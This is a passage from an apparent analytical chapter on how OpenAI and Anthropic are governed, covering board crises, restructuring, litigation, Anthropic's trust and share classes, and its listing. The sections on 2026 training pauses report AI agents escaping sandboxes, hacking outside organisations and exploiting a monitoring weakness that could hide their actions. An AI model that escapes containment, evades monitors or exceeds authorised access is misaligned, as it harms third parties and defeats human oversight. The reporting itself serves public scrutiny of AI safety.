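| Day | The board's move | Pressure from others |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | It dismisses Altman, removes Brockman as chair and makes Mira Murati interim chief executive. | Brockman and three senior researchers resign. Microsoft gets almost no warning. |
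| Saturday 18 November | It discusses Altman's return but does not agree to resign. | Investors press for his return. A planned sale of staff shares is in doubt. |
| Sunday 19 November | It appoints an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. | Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman a new laboratory of their own. |
| Monday 20 November | It stays in office. | More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to join Microsoft. Sutskever signs their letter. |
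| Tuesday 21 November | It agrees to reinstate Altman, and most of the directors leave. | Altman accepts an inquiry into his conduct and returns without a board seat. |

OpenAI's directors kept their legal authority until they chose to give it up. But by Monday, refusing to reinstate Altman would probably have left them with a nonprofit that had very few researchers. The staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft, which ran the computers OpenAI used and held a broad licence to its technology.

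*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* bases its argument about superstakeholders on these events. Banks seldom lend to a young business with such uncertain prospects, so OpenAI had paid its staff and Microsoft partly with a stake in its profits. Either could stop the work, which ordinary shareholders cannot do. OpenAI's founders had designed their safeguards against shareholders, a threat the chapter calls "virtually nonexistent" in a private company of this kind. This left nobody to counterbalance the staff and Microsoft.

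The sums involved make the argument plausible. If OpenAI had issued no new shares, an employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the company's $29 billion valuation would have had about $2.8 million at the next sale's valuation of $80 billion. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of purchases of staff shares and considered valuing their own stakes at zero. Employees who threaten to resign usually risk unemployment, but Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Staff therefore risked little by signing the letter, and they might have lost a great deal of money if Altman had left permanently.

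The chapter also suggests that the nonprofit structure kept the directors from seeing the danger. They had no shareholders to consult, and they were far from the daily concerns of staff and from the company's reliance on Microsoft. This is speculation, but it is consistent with the board's decision to dismiss its chief executive without first securing the support of staff or Microsoft. A PBC's protection from lawsuits would probably not have helped, since no lawsuit forced OpenAI's directors out.

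But money may not have been the staff's main motive. Many admired Altman, the board never gave them a detailed reason for dismissing him, and everyone could see which colleagues had signed the letter. More than 90% of employees signed, and they must have included many recent recruits who had earned few shares. Comparing these recruits with long-serving colleagues who had large holdings would help to separate loyalty from financial motives, but nobody has published such a comparison.

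A mass resignation would have crippled OpenAI whatever the staff's motives, so the chapter's point about leverage does not depend on them. But their motives do matter to whether this was drift. The volunteers who stopped Wikipedia from carrying advertisements also won by threatening to leave, and they were defending a public purpose.

It is also unclear how far safety motivated the directors. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. Toner and McCauley maintained that they had acted to protect the mission. The crisis is therefore stronger evidence about who controlled OpenAI than about any particular safety decision.

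The new board was led by the technology executive Bret Taylor, and most of its members came from the upper ranks of government and the technology industry. Altman rejoined it in March 2024. During the crisis, shortly before losing their posts, the old directors had approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to press reports, and he declined. That is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining forces with a safety-minded rival.

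### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

Investors soon wanted OpenAI to become a more conventional company. They had no votes in the nonprofit, so they put conditions on their money instead. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would receive a large shareholding and concentrate on charity, but it would lose control.

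American law requires a charity's assets to keep serving charitable purposes. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, had the power to challenge the plan. Musk, former employees and many nonprofit groups urged them to do so. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI rejected the offer, but the bid made it harder to defend a low valuation of the nonprofit's interest.

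On 5 May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It still planned to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and remove the cap on profits.

OpenAI settled the terms with the two attorneys general on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

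Whether the nonprofit gained from losing the cap depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old terms limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The figure is invented because OpenAI never published the combined caps. If the company is worth V trillion dollars, the nonprofit would have had V − 1 under the cap, or nothing if V is below 1, and it now has 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V is 1/0.74, or about 1.35, so under this assumption the nonprofit gains from the change if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion and loses if it is worth more.

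If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's stake is worth $130 billion, whereas under the cap it would have had nothing. At $10 trillion, the stake is worth $2.6 trillion, before any extra shares, instead of $9 trillion under the cap. So the nonprofit gave up the most in the case the founders had designed the cap for, in which the company builds AGI and earns more than any company before it.

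The conditions on control of OpenAI are stricter than those of an ordinary public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can stop a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of important changes.

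These terms give public officials influence that they did not have over a PBC with only private shareholders. But apart from Kolter, the same people sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company when the agreement took effect, so if the Foundation's directors removed the company's directors, they would mostly be removing themselves. The safety committee also has to rely on OpenAI's staff for much of its information, as Michels would have predicted. The agreement gives directors who are determined to put safety first more power to do so, but the existing directors decide whether to use that power.

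OpenAI's description of its mission changed too. Its tax filing for 2023 gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, the mission was only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The loss of "safely", which critics took as a sign of drift, is weak evidence of it, because the shorter wording closely follows the 2018 Charter and the purpose that the founders registered in 2015 did not mention safety either. The loss of the reference to financial return is stronger evidence, since OpenAI had just promised investors a more ordinary company.

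### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, alleging that they had accepted about $38 million from him for a charity and then used the charity to build a business for themselves and Microsoft. He owned a rival AI company by then, so a victory would also have helped him commercially.

A nine-member jury in Oakland, California, rejected Musk's main claims on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours of deliberation, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). As Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains, the jurors first had to decide whether he had sued in time. They unanimously found that he had waited too long to claim that OpenAI breached a charitable trust and that the defendants unjustly enriched themselves. Under the instructions on the verdict form, they stopped there and never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose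 or whether Microsoft had helped. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

The result shows how poorly a donor's lawsuit protects a mission. A legal deadline for suing suits a breach that happens on one day, but OpenAI changed over eight years. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had to prove a breach while the nonprofit still controlled everything and profits were capped, but waiting until the change was unmistakable risked missing the deadline.

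Musk said he would appeal. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would have let him appeal before the rest of the case finished. Mondaq reported that by August she had not done so and he had filed no notice of appeal. In late November Infobae still said he intended to appeal, so the dispute over OpenAI's purpose had apparently not reached a higher court.

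The Oakland case has a second phase, with a court-appointed mediator, according to Mondaq. Infobae calls the case closed, but its account is less detailed. In the second phase, Musk and his company xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. In a separate case in Texas, Musk's companies allege that OpenAI and Apple shut out rival chatbots by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. Apple has settled, and OpenAI's trial will begin on 15 March 2027.

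### What the founders wrote in private

Musk's lawsuit brought many of the founders' messages into the public record. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the people working on it received "startup-like compensation if it works". The combination of nonprofit ownership and startup-like pay that produced superstakeholders was therefore part of the idea from the start.

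In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the founders got closer to building AI. He explained that everyone should share in the benefits, but that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup." The exchange would have surprised outsiders who took the organisation's name as a promise to publish its work.

The messages from 2017 show that the founders distrusted one another. That September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Hassabis might create one, but Sutskever and Brockman said that Musk's own terms could make Musk a dictator instead. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

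In his diary, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November 2017 he wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then turned OpenAI into a B Corp three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had taken the diary out of context, and that Brockman was weighing how to respond to Musk's demands.

The founders' private messages about openness contradict their public statements almost from the start, which suggests some insincerity. Their early messages about profit show that they wanted both to serve a public purpose and to pay staff well. Thoughts of personal wealth appear later, once a for-profit company was under discussion. Musk was no more committed to the nonprofit than the other founders, and in 2018 he proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which could fund it. Lawyers on both sides chose these documents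 to win a case, so the record is incomplete, but it fits mixed motives under financial pressure better than a plan to deceive.

### Why OpenAI stopped training in 2026

OpenAI's decision to slow its training in 2026 seems at first to contradict this history. In July its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into the software company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. OpenAI said that for two weeks it had stopped one kind of training, which prepares models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

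In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During this second pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

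Either good intent or legal risk could explain this restraint. OpenAI's agents had entered other organisations' computers without permission, which can lead to lawsuits and prosecution. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company facing such claims needs to show that it took reasonable precautions once it knew of the danger. The timing fits the legal explanation, since the first pause followed a break-in at a company that could sue.

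Fear of further harm explains more of what OpenAI did during the second pause. It set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, a test it would not have needed if the pause were meant only to impress a court or the public. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and restricted internet access before it resumed training. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

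Outsiders had reason to be less confident. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. The Straits Times reported that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but neither nonprofit had verified the fixes.

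A company can have selfish reasons to prevent harm. An agent that escapes can damage OpenAI's own systems, leak its secrets and drive away customers, and a model that exceeds its users' instructions is a poor product. Fudenberg and Koh's race model predicts that even purely selfish firms will show restraint when a disaster would harm them too. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of good intentions, because it was probably the costliest of the three decisions and came before the model could harm any customer. But customers would have been among the first victims, so the decision could also have been sound business.

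The pauses fit the bounded claim about values because they lasted only 25 days in total and neither stopped all of OpenAI's training.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the time it resumed training. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. They alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It also said it still planned to bring in the outside evaluators Altman had promised on 12 September.

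The dispute concerned one of OpenAI's most valuable secrets, its model designs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected the three of leaking designs to an outside safety researcher. They said they had warned colleagues about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. On that account, the information outsiders would need to judge the danger would also help a rival. Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to its own employees' that month, but it also told its employees not to share model designs with them. Both companies kept the same secret from the same inspectors despite having different founders, which suggests that competition set this limit on outside scrutiny.

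## Anthropic: its trust, its safety policy and its stock market listing

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, also wanted a board that could put safety before profit. They took money from ordinary investors but let a group of outsiders with no financial stake choose most of the directors, instead of placing a nonprofit above the company. They published this plan in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's staff and investors forced its directors to take back Sam Altman.

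### The trust in 2023

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's five trustees, who are outsiders with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company wanted directors who would weigh profit properly against the public benefit at "key junctures", when its decisions would affect many people outside it. Trustees who owned no part of Anthropic would have no financial reason to prefer a quick release.

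At the end of a funding round in 2023, Anthropic created Class T stock, which only the trust could hold. The stock carried no claim on profits but let the trust elect some of the directors, rising to a majority within four years. Investors got their own board seat. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the outside lawyers who helped design the trust also described a power that would grow over time.

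A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Such a provision is sensible for an untested body whose members might prove careless or captured by someone else. But Anthropic did not publish the size of the majority, and a 2024 forum post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust could be weak even if nobody used this power. If a few large investors could end it, its directors might avoid any decision that would provoke them.

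### Who elects the seven directors

The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board as it stood in early October 2026, before the listing. Common shareholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors who held voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The trust controlled the other four seats. It had given three to Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth was vacant.

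The trust therefore had a majority of the seats but only half of the directors in office. If its three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the vacant seat.

Accounts differ on the seventh director, whom neither common shareholders nor the trust elected, because the listing changed who fills that seat. Anthropic's registration statement, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, describes only two kinds of director. The trust elects the Class T directors, who make up a majority. Shareholders elect the rest in general votes, in which the founders' Class F share carries 50.1%, so outside investors no longer have a seat that they alone can fill. NPR therefore counts four directors for the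 trust and three for the founders.

One of the trust's seats may be less secure than the others, which would leave the trust with three secure seats out of seven, one short of a majority. The registration statement gives the trust this authority only "generally", and Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, calls one of its seats "trickier".

Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the trust, and repeated that trustees hold no equity in the company. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names two other members, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety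 body, and these appointments support his view. By contrast, Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, was a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend.

A trustee such as Bernanke could still embarrass Anthropic badly by resigning in protest. But he would first have to know something was wrong, and trustees from outside AI depend heavily on the company's staff for that information.

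The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can't dismiss the chief executive directly either. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with people who agreed. That may work in a dispute that lasts months, but it may be too slow for a launch decision, which can take days.

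### The founders' share

The seven founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC and decide by majority how to vote it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Any four can therefore control its vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of Class A, the ordinary stock that the public can buy.

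The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express lists holdings that total about 1.7 billion shares, worth about $141 billion at the offer price of $83. The stock market valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, so the founders own at most about 14% of the company, yet they can win every general vote. Four of them, who together own about 8%, have enough votes to do so without the others.

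Class F rules out a hostile takeover and protects Anthropic from an investor like the hedge fund that helped to change Etsy's management. The drawback is entrenchment, which makes those in charge hard to remove whatever they do.

The other classes divide the remaining influence. Each guards against some of the usual holders of control and strengthens others.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Guards against | Strengthens |
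|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share on general matters | Deadlock among the founders | Investors, but only if the founders are split |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Suppliers who try to gain control by buying shares | Insiders, since fewer outsiders can vote |
| F | The seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | Investors and hostile buyers | Insiders, specifically the founders |
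| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters | Founders acting without staff support | Insiders, specifically the staff |
| T | The trust | Election of most directors | Investors and insiders | The trustees, who choose their own successors |

The founders' control will end at some point after most of them have left. Class E shares expire at the same time, which would leave the trust as the strongest body in the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. If the trust no longer existed either, a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board.

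For now, the founders' influence extends to the board's work. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires a company's nominating and governance committee to consist of independent directors. It exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. According to KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust was designed to give outsiders power over the board, but that power also lets an insider join a committee that would otherwise exclude her.

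### Who can dissolve the trust

The rules for ending the trust stayed obscure for three years. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as preferable to OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. In October loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is private.

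Since the listing, dissolving the trust has required the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. If the Class F share counts in that vote, the founders already have the majority, so the second condition adds nothing. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests that staff have a real say through their Class E shares.

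On either reading, the listing moved the power to end the trust from investors to insiders. This addresses much of the 2024 criticism, since large shareholders can no longer threaten the trust unless every founder agrees. Any one founder can therefore block its dissolution. If the trustees fell out with Dario Amodei, for example, he would need the agreement of all six other founders to dissolve the trust.

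But the founders and staff are the people the trust is supposed to check. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a few more months of tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise its rights. OpenAI's staff had no votes, but they defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and if they have a say in dissolving the trust, they would also have a legal route.

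In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when profit and safety conflict. The trustees can, as long as at least one founder or enough of the staff supports them. This safeguard therefore depends on the values of the founders and staff, and four decisions in 2026 give some evidence of what those values are.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models into safety levels and set safeguards for each. If a model became dangerous enough for a higher level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause until they were.

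The promise always had limits. A 2024 version of the policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the government to act. It also let the board change the policy after consulting the trust.

Version 3.0 of the safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic would now delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It promised to publish goals for its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models, in place of fixed thresholds.

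Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-funded state hackers, were probably beyond any company acting alone. Governments had not written the rules that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage.

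Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change showed how far methods for assessing risk had fallen behind the technology. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. A simpler objection is that version 3.0 drops the promise to pause when the race is close, which is when the promise matters most because a company is most tempted to cut its precautions. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead.

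The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports part of the company's case. In the model, a leader whose rivals know its position can be only as cautious as its lead allows. A promise to slow down when ahead is about the most such a developer could keep. But a small lead allows little caution, so the revised promise would reduce the risk much less than an agreement among all the developers would.

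Pressure from competitors seems the best explanation for the change, since Anthropic itself gave it as a reason. Its leaders may also have sincerely changed their minds, as they explained their reasoning at the time. But the change saved the company money, so it is poor evidence of sincerity. The promise was a statement of intent, not a commitment device, which is a rule or contract that penalizes or prevents breaking a promise. The trust, whose advice the policy required, did not publicly object.

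### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic took on military work. In November 2024 it agreed to supply its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a contractor whose software supports targeting operations. In 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It ruled out two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of that week to agree. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

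Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. On 27 August a court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a software vendor's analysis based on filings and court records. The government had the right to appeal, and such a ruling cannot force the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic again.

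The refusal is the best evidence of good intent in Anthropic's record. The contract was small, but Anthropic told the court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, because other Pentagon contractors might also stop using Claude. Anthropic also benefited, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that when he refused. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend, and the refusal gave a reason to stay to staff who might have resigned if the company had given in.

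The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic would not have been in these negotiations if it objected to military work in general. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked NPR what part of working with Palantir on targeting was "AI for humanity". Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because he considered current models too unreliable to control them, an engineering judgement that could change.

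In a single week, Anthropic's leaders gave up a promise to pause and kept two limits on military use. The same people made both decisions, so their values alone can't explain the difference. But the two decisions involved different pressures. If Anthropic had paused, it would have lost more ground each month to every rival in every market. Refusing the Pentagon put revenue at risk but left the company free to build its next model.

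Anthropic treated the likely behaviour of its rivals as decisive when considering a pause, but not when it refused to take part in mass surveillance for the Pentagon. A rival could step in there too. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, accepting use for all lawful purposes while saying that its contract ruled out the same abuses. Anthropic's leaders could consistently answer that pausing alone would have achieved nothing, whereas refusing to take part in mass surveillance was right whatever others did.

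The dispute shows that Anthropic's control structure was a defence against a large customer, but much less of one against the state, which can act through laws and orders as well as purchases. Neither the trust nor the Class F share could prevent the government's June 2026 order to suspend two models.

### Mythos and the training pauses

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would restrict access to a new model, Claude Mythos. In internal tests the model had found and exploited previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers, so criminals could have used it to break into computers. Anthropic gave access to selected partners, who could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software first. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards against dangerous cyber, biological and chemical uses, but kept the original Mythos restricted.

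Anthropic held back a finished product that customers would have paid for, and the people most at risk were outside the company. That makes the decision stronger evidence of good intent than a delay to protect its own secrets would be. The decision also served Anthropic's interests, since many possible victims were customers, and a wave of attacks using its model would have invited lawsuits and regulation. The restriction also advertised how powerful the model was. But a company that cared only about revenue could have released the model with weaker safeguards and called them adequate.

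Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them to delay Mythos "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". His observation fits version 3.0 closely, because Anthropic held back when it believed it had a lead. Since the founders also wanted the delay, the episode does not show whether the trustees could have imposed it.

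Besides the delay of more than a month to guard against theft, Anthropic paused some training that year after a safety failure. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests its staff had set up incorrectly. In a post on 31 August, the company said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused training for several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error.

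The August pause resembles OpenAI's after the attack on Hugging Face. Both companies stopped the particular work that had gone wrong, both could have faced legal claims from the organisations their systems had entered, and both resumed within weeks. Since the companies have different founders and structures, the similarity suggests that neither the nonprofit nor the trust produced the restraint. The obvious danger, and perhaps the fear of being sued, would have been enough reason to pause.

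Anthropic still developed AI quickly despite these pauses. METR concluded in November 2026 that the company's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate. It estimated that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's own AI tools, which help its researchers, and found no clear bottleneck that would stop it. A pause of a few weeks helps safety work catch up with model development only if the company uses the time well, and at double the speed, each week of ordinary development leaves safety researchers with more to catch up on.

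### The listing and Amodei's pledge

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. NPR reported that it raised a record $81.3 billion, and another $26 billion from a private sale. Before he rang the opening bell, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said.

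That pledge goes further than Anthropic's written policy, because version 3.0 makes a delay depend on a lead over competitors and Amodei's promise did not. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own. The speech changes neither document, and it leaves Amodei to decide how much confidence is enough. The pledge still gives outsiders a public standard to hold him to if Anthropic releases a risky model to keep up with a rival.

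Amodei also claimed, with some justification, that the listing strengthened the company's resolve by improving its finances. The money Anthropic raised, plus the cash and short-term investments it held in June, comes to roughly $239 billion, more than three times the computing bill due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic could therefore afford a delay even more easily than before the listing, whereas OpenAI in 2024 had depended on investors who could ask for their money back.

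Besides the need to survive, Anthropic could face pressure from its share price. Tallarita expects the price to fall when the company makes a safety decision that costs it money, which would give investors reason to press the company. Outside investors can't outvote the founders, so the pressure would have to influence decisions mainly through people inside the company who also own shares.

NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of equity, an average of some $44 million each. If that total includes the founders' shares, the average for the other employees is about $17 million. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, since early recruits own far more than recent ones. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depended on what the company did next. Kreps expects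 the money to raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

The founders have tried to limit this effect on themselves by pledging 80% of their equity to charity, as Reuters reported. A 1% fall in the share price would reduce the value of each founder's holding by about $200 million, but after the pledge the founder would bear only about $40 million of that and the charities would bear the other $160 million. Someone who wants to be rich would care less about the share price after such a pledge, but someone who wants to cure diseases might care just as much as before, because a higher price would pay for more research.

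The same reasoning applies to employees. According to Mowshowitz, they receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most say to people who have already given up some of their wealth and are probably more committed to the mission than their colleagues. But their charities need Anthropic's share price to stay high, so the alliance of founders and employees against the trust that Tallarita describes could form even if none of them were greedy.

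The listing also made some suppliers into larger shareholders. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which halved the additional financing Anthropic could request from it to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers Anthropic loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion. Nonvoting Class N stock keeps such partners from using their shares to choose directors or win general votes, but Anthropic still gets chips and credit from them. If a safety delay led Anthropic to use less computing than planned, these companies could lose money as suppliers and as shareholders, and they could respond when Anthropic next asked for more capacity.

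## What staff report: interviews, surveys, open letters and resignations

Anthropic's trust can restrain the company only while a founder or enough of the staff support it, so employees' beliefs and their ability to act on them matter a great deal. Researchers have asked technology workers about both since the late 2010s. Most participants in the main studies worked on fairness, privacy or bias before ChatGPT, and few of them probably had as much money at stake as the staff of a frontier AI company do now. The studies therefore describe an earlier period, but they show in detail what happens when a company pays people to raise objections.

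### People paid to object

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known technology firms who were responsible for ethics or had made it their personal mission. They saw no reason to doubt these people's motives. But the interviewees worked among colleagues who believed that the most capable people should decide, that technology can solve social problems and that the market rewards the best solutions. A checklist for engineers fits those beliefs much better than a decision not to build something.

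Financial pressure also limited firms' work on ethics. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a firm that followed rules its rivals ignored would be at a disadvantage. Firms tended to take up ethics only once they were confident of surviving, and then largely to avoid lawsuits and scandals. They learned from each other's public failures but seldom heard about products that rivals had decided not to launch. Metcalf and colleagues call the result "blinkered isomorphism", because firms that copy one another end up with the same blind spots.

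For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019 who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Eleven of them did this work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Their employers mostly acted when journalists or regulators pushed them, and some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out. At a workshop on the early results, participants recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a product.

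*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 staff, of whom 21 were mainly ethics workers and four worked in machine learning without that focus. Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics workers but told them there was no time before the launch. Managers judged product teams by measures such as revenue or monthly users, and wanted proof that a safeguard would save more money than it cost. The ethics workers had to rely on personal relationships because they lacked authority, and frequent reorganisations broke those relationships up; one intern had three bosses in three months.

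Ali and colleagues interpret this as decoupling, and their evidence fits Meyer and Rowan's theory well. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because such problems rarely came up, although academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. An ethics worker at another company resigned because he expected to have to stop a launch at the last minute, with nobody to protect him.

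Some ethics workers got further by presenting objections as ways to improve the product. One said she very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics". In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder drew on 75 interviews and found that some ethics practices gained legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers. These tactics work when the harm also makes the product worse or is easy to count. They would be less useful to someone worried about a rare disaster that would mostly hurt strangers.

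### What engineers could change

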